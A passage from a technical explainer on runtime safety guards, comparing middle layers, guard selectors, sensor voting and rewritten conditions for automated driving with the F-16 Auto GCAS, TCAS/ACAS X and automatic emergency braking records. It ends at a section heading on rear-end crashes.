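*SafetyNet* (2021) trained a planner on 300 hours of driving and tested it in simulation with and without a layer that could replace its planned path with a safer one. The layer reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortably hard braking by 92%. It also increased passive behaviour by 29.5%, because the car drove more conservatively. These results do not show how much such a layer would reduce the interventions of an assured emergency brake behind it.

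*The Safety Shell* (2023) compares several multi-channel designs in simulation. In tests with faults in the first two channels, a design with a third channel of limited ability kept the car operating more often. A guard based on RSS, the distance rules from Mobileye, never kept the car operating in tests where an object stayed in front of it. Its interventions required braking at 8 metres per second squared, while the three-channel design braked that hard in only one type of test, at speeds above 10 metres per second.

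A middle layer can also avoid a full fallback when only part of the perception fails. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) presents a design in which a monitor checks for inconsistencies between several AI perception models, and a voter excludes any model that deviates strongly from the others. The car can continue with the remaining models, and a separate perception system without AI is the backup.

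With a middle layer, the car makes more unnecessary small manoeuvres. It may change lanes for every empty box, and changing lanes has its own risks. If the final guard covers only forward collisions, it won't stop the middle layer from steering into a car alongside. Engineers therefore have to restrict what the middle layer may do or add a guard against side collisions.

Designers also have to test the layers together. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that unintended differences between layers can cause unnecessary interventions, while too much similarity weakens the case that the layers fail differently. The final guard's coverage may also change, as it did when Terrosi and colleagues trained their driving network further.

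### Matching each guard to its conditions

A guard for a single micro-ODD can be less conservative than one that has to work everywhere. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can rely on braking at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road, 5 on a wet one and 2 on snow. The stopping-distance formula gives about 29, 40 and 100 metres. A single guard for all three would have to assume snow and would brake for anything within 100 metres, even on a dry day. A separate guard for dry roads would let the car get about 71 metres closer before intervening.

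Bloomfield and Rushby propose a set of assured guards and a selector that recognises the current micro-ODD and activates the matching guard. The guards can differ in their limits, sensors and responses. In traffic, a forward-looking radar could trigger emergency braking. On a highway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead, and the guard could slow the car instead of stopping it.

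Leaving all the guards active would remove the need for a selector, but the car would then brake as soon as any guard triggered. On the dry road, the snow guard would still brake at 100 metres.

#### When the selector is wrong

If the selector activates the snow guard on a dry road, the car brakes too early, which is a false alarm. If it activates the dry-road guard on snow, braking doesn't start until the car is 29 metres from an obstacle. The car then slows at only 2 metres per second squared and hits the obstacle at about 17 metres per second, or 38 mph. This can happen even though the guard follows its verified rules exactly, because the proof does not apply to snow.

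The selector can therefore determine how safe the car is overall. If each guard fails on one demand in a million when used under the right conditions, but the selector makes a dangerous choice on one in 1,000, the car is unprotected on about one demand in 1,000. Like the common-cause term in the Sizewell analysis, the selector's error rate limits how much engineers gain by improving the guards.

Designers can make dangerous choices rarer by having the selector use the most cautious guard whenever its choice is uncertain. This works for dry, wet and snowy roads because the snow guard is safe on all three, but it may not work when the guards cover different hazards. A guard for highway driving might monitor only the lane ahead, while one for city streets also monitors the crossings, so neither is a safe substitute for the other everywhere.

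Changes in conditions are also difficult to handle. A car might be following another at a distance that is safe on a dry road when both reach an icy bridge. If the selector switches guards only then, the car will already be outside the new guard's safe set. To prevent this, the selector has to detect the ice early enough for the car to slow down and drop back before it reaches the bridge.

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that an assured selector would probably need machine learning, but that its task was simple enough for the trustworthiness approach to provide adequate assurance. In their 2025 revision, they also consider it conceivable that engineers could build one without AI. That may be true for telling a highway from a city street, but recognising ice before the car reaches it seems much harder. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the arrangement but report no tests of it, so nobody can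 yet say how many false alarms it would prevent.

### Changing the decision rule

When a car has several sensors, designers can reduce false alarms by changing how it combines their answers. Suppose a camera, a radar and a lidar each judge whether the car must brake. Each misses one hazard in 1,000 and raises a false alarm on one safe check in 1,000, and their errors are independent. The results depend on how many have to agree:

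| The car brakes if | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects a hazard | 1 in a billion | About 3 in 1,000 |
| At least two do | About 3 in a million | About 3 in a million |
| All three do | About 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

As Driving Vision News reported in *Mobileye CEO Presentation* (2025), Mobileye objects to braking whenever any one sensor signals for it because this triples the probability of needless braking. A majority vote reduces both needless and missed braking, since two sensors must be wrong for the decision to be wrong.

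A majority vote doesn't work for every decision. If three systems estimate where the car's lane is, they may give three slightly different answers, and none of them has a majority. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe an alternative in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. They use three systems:

- The *primary* predicts where the lane is.
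- The *guardian* checks whether that prediction is valid.
- The *fallback* makes its own prediction of where the lane is.

If the guardian accepts the primary's prediction, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback's. The result can be wrong in three ways:

1. The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its prediction.
2. The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its prediction, and the fallback is wrong too.
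3. The primary is right, but the guardian rejects its prediction and the fallback is wrong.

Each of these requires at least two errors. If each system is wrong with probability ε and the errors are independent, the probabilities add up to

3ε² − 2ε³,

which is the same as for a majority vote. With an ε of one in 1,000, the final answer is wrong about three times in a million.

This scheme makes most false alarms harmless, though not less frequent. The guardian may still reject one good prediction in 1,000, but the car then follows the fallback's prediction, which is nearly always good too. This works only if the fallback can do the same job as the primary. If it could only stop the car, every false alarm would still cause a needless stop.

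The scheme resembles the Simplex architecture, except that all three systems can be unproven. The calculation relies on their errors being independent instead.

#### How much depends on independence

Independence greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes how BMW assured its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Three sensors vote on whether to brake for a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, they miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate the sensors' failure probabilities at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors will miss the pedestrian in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Reaching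 the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters, all ending in a successful stop, which is 100 times as many.

The example is deliberately simplified, and the framework includes a later step for analysing dependent failures. That step matters because a correlation of only 0.01 between each pair of sensors would make the probability three to six times as high, depending on how often all three failed together.

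In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) examined the independence assumption. Suppose two systems each fail with a small probability p, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that the failures are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. The probability that both fail is approximately

ρp + p².

If each system fails once in 10,000 cases, the formula gives these results:

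| Correlation | Both systems fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million |
| 0.01 | About 1 in a million |
| 0.6 | About 1 in 17,000 |

Even a correlation as low as 0.01, which Gottschalk and colleagues say is rare in nature, makes a joint failure about 100 times more likely than if the two systems failed independently. At a correlation of 0.6, adding the second system hardly helps.

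They then measured correlations between small neural networks that classified handwritten letters and simple photographs. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when the networks were trained on the same data and 0.57 to 0.66 when they were trained on separate data. Using different network designs as well made almost no further difference. For the eighth of the images that the networks classified most confidently, the correlation was 0.99 or higher, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other almost always was too.

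A special training method could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Showing the networks a three-dimensional digit from different directions, to crudely imitate different sensors, helped more than the other methods but still left the networks far from independent.

These networks were much simpler than the ones in cars and made far more errors, and Gottschalk and colleagues say that their results don't directly apply to cameras, lidars and radars. Sensors that work in different ways have different weaknesses, so a metal bridge that confuses a radar may not confuse a camera. *The Mobileye Safety Methodology* makes this argument for separate camera and lidar-radar subsystems. It multiplies their probabilities of missing an object and validates each subsystem against a much less demanding target than the whole. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues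 earlier used the same reasoning for "ghosts", or false detections, as well as misses. But different sensors share some difficulties. Fog affects both cameras and lidars, and a pedestrian in an unusual position may confuse any system that learned from ordinary examples.

The more serious objection is that independence is hard to demonstrate. To gain the full benefit in the example, engineers would have to show that the correlation is no higher than about one in 10,000. That would take between 270 million and 1.4 billion test cases by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, depending on the confidence required. Testing the combined system directly would take between 300 million and 920 million cases without a failure. The saving in test data therefore disappears once engineers have to prove independence.

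Voting can still be useful. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that diverse systems are generally more reliable than single ones, and that engineers can validate modest confidence that the systems fail independently and detect signs that they don't. The objection applies to claims of one failure in 100 million, but not to claims of one in a few thousand.

### Rewriting the guard's condition

Designers can also rewrite a condition so that it tolerates more perception errors but means the same thing when perception is perfect. *Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, 2024) explains how, using the example of flat obstacles, such as debris, in front of a car. The paper divides the area ahead into a grid of 15 cells and assumes that any obstacle too big for the car to drive over covers at least six of them.

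The obvious rule is to report an obstacle if at least one cell appears occupied. With perfect perception, a rule that requires six occupied cells would give the same answers, because there would always be either none or at least six. With imperfect perception, the two rules behave very differently. Suppose the car wrongly sees an empty cell as occupied 20% of the time and correctly recognises an occupied cell 85% of the time, with independent errors. The table shows how often each rule is wrong, for a road with no obstacle and a road with one obstacle of exactly six cells:

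| Occupied cells required | Reports an obstacle on an empty road | Misses a real obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 0.0002% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 16.6% |

Fränzle and Hein mainly consider conditions that permit a risky manoeuvre, such as swerving into the oncoming lane to avoid an obstacle. A wrong "yes" is then dangerous, while a wrong "no" only means that the car doesn't swerve when it could. For an emergency brake, a wrong "no" is the dangerous error because the brake misses a hazard, and a wrong "yes" is a false alarm. Requiring six cells in the brake's condition would reduce false alarms to about a sixteenth, but the brake would miss one obstacle in six.

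A finer grid should improve this trade-off, because an obstacle would cover many more cells and random errors would average out. This depends on errors in different cells being independent, which Fränzle and Hein acknowledge is unrealistic for neighbouring cells. A reflection that makes one cell look occupied will probably affect the cells around it, and a large enough reflection satisfies any of these rules.

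For more complicated conditions, Fränzle and Hein propose choosing the rule automatically. Some combinations of cells can never occur, such as a single occupied cell in the example, so the designers can choose how the rule treats them. An optimisation program searches for the choice that permits the manoeuvre as often as possible while keeping dangerous errors below a set limit. For an emergency brake, engineers would instead limit missed hazards and minimise false alarms. The basic method becomes impractical with many more than 20 cells. They suggest using symmetry to handle more, but had no experimental results when they published the paper.

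The new rule also depends on the assumption about the metal's size. If a dangerous piece covered only four cells, the one-cell rule would very probably detect it, but the six-cell rule would miss it even with perfect perception.

### What happens to the final guarantee

These methods differ in whether engineers can add them without weakening the assurance of an existing guard:

| Method | Effect on the final guard's guarantee | What engineers newly have to trust |
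|---|---|---|
| Shared free space | Unchanged | That the channel cannot alter the guard's free space |
| Certificates | Depends on evidence that the primary system selects | The signed sensor readings and the rule for sufficient evidence |
| Middle layer | Unchanged for the hazards the guard covers | That the layer's own manoeuvres are safe |
| Several guards | Holds only when the selector is right | The selector |
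| Primary, guardian and fallback | Replaced by a statistical claim | That the three systems fail independently |
| Rewritten condition | Unchanged only with perfect perception | Assumptions about the size of hazards and the pattern of errors |

Shared free space and a middle layer are the safest additions because the final guard keeps its own information and limits and can override everything else. If either addition works badly, the main result should be more needless interventions. An error in a selector or a rewritten condition can stop the guard from acting on a real hazard, so engineers need evidence for those two changes that is as strong as the evidence for the guard.

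Mobileye's scheme is easier to justify as a middle layer than as the last line of defence. With an assured emergency brake behind it, the scheme would only have to make the brake's interventions rare. This requires only modest independence, which engineers can test for. The brake still could not tell an empty box from a boulder, so the car would have to slow down for both or steer around them.

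## The record in aircraft

The US Air Force fitted F-16s with six different ground-collision warning systems over the years before it gave the aircraft a guard that could take over. Amy Burns, who managed the Air Force Research Laboratory's collision-avoidance programme, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour did not change with the warning systems. A warning cannot help a pilot who has passed out. The warnings also often came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off.

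In a *controlled flight into terrain*, a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often after losing consciousness or losing track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on the F-16 in late 2014. The primary system it guards is a human pilot, but its designers faced the same tradeoff between protection and false alarms as the designers of a guard for an AI.

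### Predicting the recovery

The system needs no new sensors. It repeats the following steps throughout the flight, using a digital terrain map that the pilot loads before takeoff:

1. It finds the aircraft's position from GPS and inertial navigation.
2. It scans the part of the map that the aircraft could soon reach and keeps only the highest point at each distance. This reduces the landscape to a two-dimensional profile.
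3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, divides this path into a short delay, a roll to wings level with a 5 g pull, and a straight climb.
4. If the predicted path touches the terrain profile plus a safety buffer, the system takes control and flies the recovery.

The terrain profile is a simple, conservative local model. A peak slightly to the left of the aircraft's path counts as straight ahead. The domain model is much more detailed and includes the aircraft's weight, its external stores and the thrust available.

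Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue from May 2016. A student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft was shouting "two recover" over the radio for the third time when Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Preventing collisions comes third

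The designers ranked their requirements in an order that seems backwards for a safety system:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Under the first requirement, the system must not put the aircraft into an uncontrollable state, and the pilot must be able to interrupt a recovery. Under the second, the pilot can turn the system off or select a mode with smaller safety buffers for low-level flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance.

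Pilots can turn the system off, which explains much of the ranking. During development, one pilot predicted that a single false "fly-up", or needless recovery, would probably make pilots do so. Suppose one guard can prevent 98% of ground collisions, but its false alarms lead pilots to switch it off for half of their flying time. If those hours are as dangerous as the rest, it prevents 49% of collisions. A guard that can prevent only 90% but stays on all the time would save far more pilots.

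### Waiting until the last second

To decide how early a recovery was too early, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles. The pilots started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, then rated its timing and their anxiety. The researchers measured the *available reaction time*, which is how much longer the pilot could have waited and still just cleared the ground with the best possible recovery.

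The team took a limit of 1.5 seconds from this 1995 study. A recovery that begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call this interval the *nuisance budget*. Burns said the team designed the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left.

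Earlier systems used height above the ground, which is a poor measure for an aircraft that dives at many different speeds and angles. An aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second. A guard that intervenes five seconds before the last possible moment starts the recovery 625 metres higher than necessary. Intervening half a second before that moment reduces the excess to about 63 metres.

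Waiting reduces false alarms because it reveals what the pilot intends. Five seconds before the last moment, a pilot diving to fire at a target may be on the same path as one who has passed out. The first pilot will pull up during the next few seconds, so nearly everyone still diving in the last second needs help.

Late activation also makes alarms easier to judge afterwards. If a guard intervenes ten seconds before a possible crash, nobody can be sure that the pilot would not have recovered. There is much less doubt if it intervenes half a second before.

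A guard can wait this long only if it predicts the recovery accurately. If the prediction could be wrong by a second in either direction, a guard that must never be late would have to be set to act one second before the last safe moment, and it would sometimes act two seconds before. Prediction is easier for the F-16 because the ground does not move and engineers know how the aircraft responds to its controls.

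### What the flight tests found

The Air Force had been developing automatic recovery on a research F-16 for 22 years when Skoog summarised the work in 2009. More than 40 pilots had evaluated it in over 2,500 automatic recoveries, and in 1995 the system had saved the research aircraft from a crash. In the next round of tests, the crews planned to begin with at least four seconds of reaction time to spare and work down in steps to no less than 1.5. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* puts the number of automatic recoveries in those tests at more than 2,000. Engineers later adjusted the predicted paths and the altitude buffers to reduce nuisance recoveries further.

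On the project's final test flight, the aircraft flew low through the canyons of the Sierra Nevada to test whether the system would intervene needlessly. A Lockheed designer on board saw the aircraft kicking up dirt from the desert floor with "no nuisance activations", according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*. The result is encouraging, but one flight without a false alarm is weak evidence of the rate over thousands of hours.

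More detailed figures come from the F-35, which has a very similar system. Peticolas, Ascencio and colleagues (2019), in *F-35 AGCAS Testing*, report how much reaction time was left when the recoveries began:

| Test dives | Recoveries within the 1.5-second limit | Average time left | Longest time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.1% | 1.74 s | 5.01 s |
| Shallower than 45° | 50.6% | 1.60 s | 4.31 s |
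| Steeper than 45° | 20.0% | 2.17 s | 5.01 s |
| Shallower than 20°, banked less than 140° | 53.6% | 1.51 s | 2.67 s |

More than half of the recoveries therefore began earlier than the written requirement allowed. The system always calculated that less than 1.5 seconds remained, but the aircraft recovered better than the model predicted, so it actually had more time. A conservative domain model usually makes a guard intervene too early, and it did so here even though the designers worked hard to avoid false alarms. The conservative model also kept the aircraft out of the safety buffer above the terrain, except for one slight entry.

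These recoveries came from dives that the testers set up to trigger the system, so the table shows how early it acts, not how often it would disturb ordinary flying. The team considered the 1.5-second limit meaningful only for shallow dives. To test for needless recoveries, pilots flew realistic manoeuvres such as strafing runs and rated any that occurred on a scale from a brief deviation to an unsafe one.

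Peticolas and colleagues also describe a false alarm that better modelling removed. In a split-S, a pilot rolls upside down and pulls through half a loop to come out level in the opposite direction. The F-16's system sometimes intervened needlessly when pilots did this at high g, because it overestimated how much height the aircraft would lose in the recovery. The F-35 version has "pull-through" logic that predicts a smaller loss of height in these manoeuvres. If that prediction is right, the system can wait longer before intervening without adding risk.

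Two chevrons move toward each other on the pilot's display as a recovery approaches. Several F-35 pilots found even these visual cues distracting during low strafing runs and wanted to be able to turn them off.

The US Navy has since tested a comparable system, ATAWS, on the Marine Corps' older F/A-18 Hornets. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes 64 test flights, 16 of them flown mainly to check for needless warnings and recoveries over desert and mountains. The testers found only minor anomalies, and none required a design change. Aviation Week reported in 2026 that the Navy's newer Super Hornets and Growlers will get Auto GCAS itself.

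### Aircraft and pilots saved

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli division gave the same figures as minimums when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) adds three F-22s to the aircraft saved. The F-22 has a cruder version that uses a preset altitude instead of scanning the terrain.

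The F-16 count may be out of date, because the Lockheed Martin page that gives it also describes plans for 2019 and 2020 as still in the future. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, gives a slightly lower count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

These counts cover only the benefit. A full comparison would also need the number of needless recoveries in service and the hours flown with the system switched on. Still, each rescue saves a life or an expensive aircraft, while a needless recovery usually takes a few seconds from a mission. False alarms would outweigh a dozen rescues only if they were very frequent or led pilots to switch the system off.

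### Which accidents remain

The Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. Some of the remaining collisions happen because the recovery would begin too late or because an interlock blocks it. Besides the interlocks for landing and aerial refuelling, the F-16's system has interlocks for when the aircraft is flying too slowly, its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or a supporting subsystem has failed. An aircraft can crash under any of these conditions, much as the A340 ran short of fuel while a rule blocked its backup warning.

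Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in late 2014, before their aircraft had Auto GCAS. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one became disoriented over the Gulf of Mexico and the other lost his bearings on a landing approach. A pilot whom the system had saved wrote that it might have prevented both crashes. The second case is less certain, because the system might have treated the approach as a landing and not intervened.

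Designers can sometimes remove an interlock by giving the fallback more control. The F-16 has a low-speed interlock because a slow aircraft may lack the energy to pull up. The F-35's system can increase the throttle by itself, so it doesn't need that interlock.

The system also protects only against terrain on its map, and not every aircraft has it. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, about two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s and all its active F-22s had Auto GCAS. Many older F-16s had analogue flight-control computers, so engineers had to add hardware before they could install the software.

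Pilots could also rely on the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can fly. The last-second design assumes that pilots still fly as they did before they had the system.

### From TCAS to ACAS X

A guard against collisions between aircraft has a harder task, because the other aircraft moves and its pilot's intentions are unknown. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. Pilots normally carry out the instruction themselves.

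TCAS mainly relies on an estimate of the time to closest approach:

time = distance between the aircraft / speed at which they are closing.

Two aircraft 12 kilometres apart and closing at 400 metres per second would meet in 30 seconds. TCAS chooses an instruction if this time falls below a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, and the aircraft also seem likely to be too close vertically. Engineers wrote these rules by hand and added exceptions over many years as they found cases the rules handled badly.

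Many unnecessary alerts occur because TCAS assumes that a climbing aircraft will keep climbing. Suppose an aircraft is 1,500 feet below another and climbing at 3,000 feet a minute, with 30 seconds until they pass. If it kept climbing, it would reach the other's altitude just as they met. But air traffic control has told its pilot to level off 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, which will happen in ten seconds. TCAS does not receive that instruction, so it may issue an alert.

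MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed the successor, ACAS X, for the FAA. Its engineers specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out when to alert. The model includes the chance that either aircraft will change its vertical speed. A collision has a very high cost, an alert has a small one, and reversing an earlier instruction has a further cost. The computer then calculates the lowest expected cost, J, for each situation s:

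J(s) = minimum over a of [C(s, a) + average of J(s′)].

Here a is a possible instruction (or no instruction), C is its immediate cost, and s′ is the situation one step later. The calculation starts at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known, and works backwards. Engineers store the results in a large table, so the aircraft's computer only has to look up the current situation, allowing for uncertainty in its measurements.

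A simplified example shows how this can prevent an unnecessary alert. Suppose a collision costs 10,000 units and an alert costs 10, and there is a 2% chance that the climbing aircraft will not level off. An alert now is certain to prevent a collision, at a cost of 10. If the system waits ten seconds, it will see whether the aircraft has levelled off, but a late alert fails 1% of the time. The expected cost of waiting is

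0.02 × (10 + 0.01 × 10,000) = 2.2 units,

so the system should wait. If a late alert failed 10% of the time, waiting would cost 20.2 units, and the system should alert immediately. Auto GCAS waits for the same reason, but its designers chose one time limit for all situations, while the ACAS X table can have a different answer for each.

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos report in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) that the new approach reduced both collision risk and alerts in simulated encounters, compared with TCAS. Moving a threshold alone usually reduces one only by increasing the other. The new approach can reduce both because its table uses information that the old rules handled crudely, such as how likely a climbing aircraft is to level off. The results depend on how closely the simulated encounters resemble real traffic.

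Pilots do not accept every alert, even when there are fewer of them. Helicopter pilots who flew with a version called ACAS Xr in a full-motion simulator overrode its instructions fairly often. Their usual reasons were that they were close to the ground, or that the instruction to level off came before they thought they had enough separation.

A table of this size is also harder to review than a list of rules. The instructions in the ACAS X table were optimised to be good on average. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used a theorem prover to work out when an instruction is safe under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move. They found situations in which a version of the table conflicted with their result, so its instructions might not be safe in those cases.

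### How people respond to false alarms

The designers of Auto GCAS assumed that pilots would lose trust in it if it gave false alarms. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, the chevrons and the familiar recovery manoeuvre. These interviews are good evidence of what experienced pilots care about, but they did not measure what pilots do after a false alarm. Skoog, who co-wrote the interview study, had managed NASA's part of the Auto GCAS project.

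Laboratory studies measure behaviour more directly. Psychologists distinguish *compliance*, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which means carrying on without checking when it is silent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested the expectation that false alarms would reduce compliance and missed faults would reduce reliance. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor a system for faults. Alarms that tended to miss faults appeared to reduce only reliance, while those that tended to sound needlessly reduced both and hurt overall performance more.

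Air traffic controllers are a contrasting case. Their computers warn them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined recordings of 495 such alerts and judged 45% of them false. The share ranged from 28% to 58% across control centres. If false alarms taught controllers to ignore warnings, controllers at centres with a higher share of them should have responded less often or more slowly to true alerts.

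Controllers in those centres left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these were true alerts or that responses were slower. Controllers had often told an aircraft to change course before the alert sounded. The researchers concluded that the high rate of false alerts was not causing a "cry wolf" effect.

The controllers' work probably explains much of the difference. They watch the same aircraft on their own screens, so they can check an alert quickly and dismiss a false one with little more than a glance. The students had to take their attention away from another task. A pilot whose aircraft suddenly rolls and pulls 5 g cannot dismiss a false alarm that way. The controllers' results therefore do not show that people would tolerate a guard that takes control needlessly almost half the time.

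The reason for a false alarm can matter too. Lees and Lee (2007) compared two kinds of unnecessary collision warning in a driving simulator. Warnings with no apparent cause reduced drivers' trust, but warnings about situations that could plausibly have become dangerous did not. The second kind even made drivers more likely to respond. This suggests that people may tolerate a conservative guard more readily than a faulty one, at least if they can see what it reacted to. But the study tested warnings, and drivers may be less tolerant of a car that brakes by itself.

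### What the standard asks for

ASTM F3269, the industry standard for run time assurance, leaves much of this trade-off to the designer. The 2021 edition describes a guard's components and how to determine its safe boundary and the hazards it covers. Engineers must develop each component to the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. Hobbs and colleagues note that the standard allows several fallbacks, for example to avoid the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones, but that researchers are still working out how best to combine them.

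The standard's stated scope does not include a limit on needless interventions. Under the FAA's guidance on cockpit warnings, designers should prevent unnecessary alerts, but the guidance covers messages to the crew, not guards that take control. So designers who want to limit how often or how early a guard intervenes must write their own requirement, as the Auto GCAS team did with its 1.5-second requirement.

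## The record on roads

Nearly every new car in the United States now has a guard, automatic emergency braking (AEB), though the primary system it guards is usually a human driver. In 2016, 20 manufacturers promised to fit AEB to almost all their models. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that they have finished the last stage, which covered heavy pickups and vans of up to 10,000 pounds. AEB is the most widely deployed simple guard, so it provides the best evidence of what such guards do in ordinary use.

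### How the brake decides

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes the usual design of automatic emergency braking in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Sensors measure the distance to an object ahead and its speed. The car warns the driver if a collision seems imminent, brakes by itself if the driver does not respond, and adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently.

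Time to collision is distance divided by closing speed, as in TCAS. A car travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that decelerate it at b, has to start braking when that time falls to v / (2b). The times in the table are for a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared and exclude the time the brakes take to reach full force.

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Distance from the obstacle |
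|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 0.7 s | 8 m |
| 80 km/h | 1.4 s | 31 m |
| 100 km/h | 1.7 s | 48 m |
| 145 km/h | 2.5 s | 101 m |

Unlike braking time, the time needed for the two-metre swerve described earlier is one second at any forward speed. Above about 58 km/h, the last moment to brake therefore comes before the last moment to swerve. At 80 km/h, a brake meant to prevent any contact must act about 0.4 seconds before an attentive driver runs out of time to steer round the obstacle, so it will sometimes act needlessly even if the sensors are perfect. Designers can avoid this by making the brake act later, but the car will then sometimes hit the obstacle at reduced speed.

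Designers also have to decide how much evidence of an obstacle the system needs before it brakes. Some of NHTSA's test cars had only a camera, and others combined a camera with radar. Requiring the readings from two sensors to agree should prevent some false alarms, but it takes time. If it takes half a second, a car travelling at 80 km/h has to detect the obstacle 42 metres away to start braking at 31 metres. The supplier Bosch told NHTSA that in tests above about 75 km/h, it had trouble combining the sensors' readings reliably in time.

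Manufacturers also limit the speeds at which automatic braking works. NHTSA found no system that operated below 5 km/h, and some cars that did well at high speed did not brake below 10 km/h. At such low speeds, a car may be squeezing through a crowded parking garage, and some vehicles have to push objects deliberately.

The emergency brake that Bloomfield and Rushby consider assurable needs only a simple sensor such as radar. Many current brakes also have to recognise pedestrians, usually with a camera and machine learning. In the terms used earlier, a car that relies on such a brake is unassuredly guarded, however simple the braking rule is. The road record shows how useful these brakes are, but it can't support a claim that they almost never miss a hazard.

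### How many crashes the brake prevents

The largest studies come from PARTS, a partnership of car manufacturers and NHTSA that pools data on vehicle equipment and crashes. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. The researchers matched these to police reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million that had been in crashes.

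The studies mainly used *quasi-induced exposure*, a method that compares crashes automatic emergency braking (AEB) should prevent with control crashes it should not affect. Suppose that for every 200 control crashes, cars without AEB have 100 relevant crashes and cars with AEB have 51. If the control crashes reflect how much each group drives, AEB has reduced relevant crashes by 49%.

That is close to the actual result. Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1% less often, and had such crashes with moderate or worse injuries 55.3% less often. The reduction in all such crashes rose from 44% to 53% with newer generations of the technology. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) summarises an earlier PARTS study, which also found that AEB cut these crashes by about half.

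The results for pedestrians and cyclists are much weaker. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 8.5% fewer frontal crashes with people outside vehicles. The estimated reduction for fatal or serious injuries was 10%, but there were too few cases to be confident of any reduction. IIHS had earlier estimated a 25% to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain. A smaller benefit is plausible because a pedestrian is harder to detect than the back of a car and can step into the road with little warning.

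PARTS knew which cars had AEB when they left the factory, but not whether it was on at the time of the crash. If some drivers had switched it off, the study underestimates the effect of AEB when it is on. Every car with AEB also had a collision warning, so some of the measured benefit came from drivers reacting to the warning.

The 49% figure covers only crashes in which the equipped car hit the one in front. If a car brakes for nothing and the driver behind runs into it, the crash is attributed to the car behind. The main measure of AEB's benefit therefore leaves out the most obvious harm from its false alarms.

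### When the car behind cannot stop

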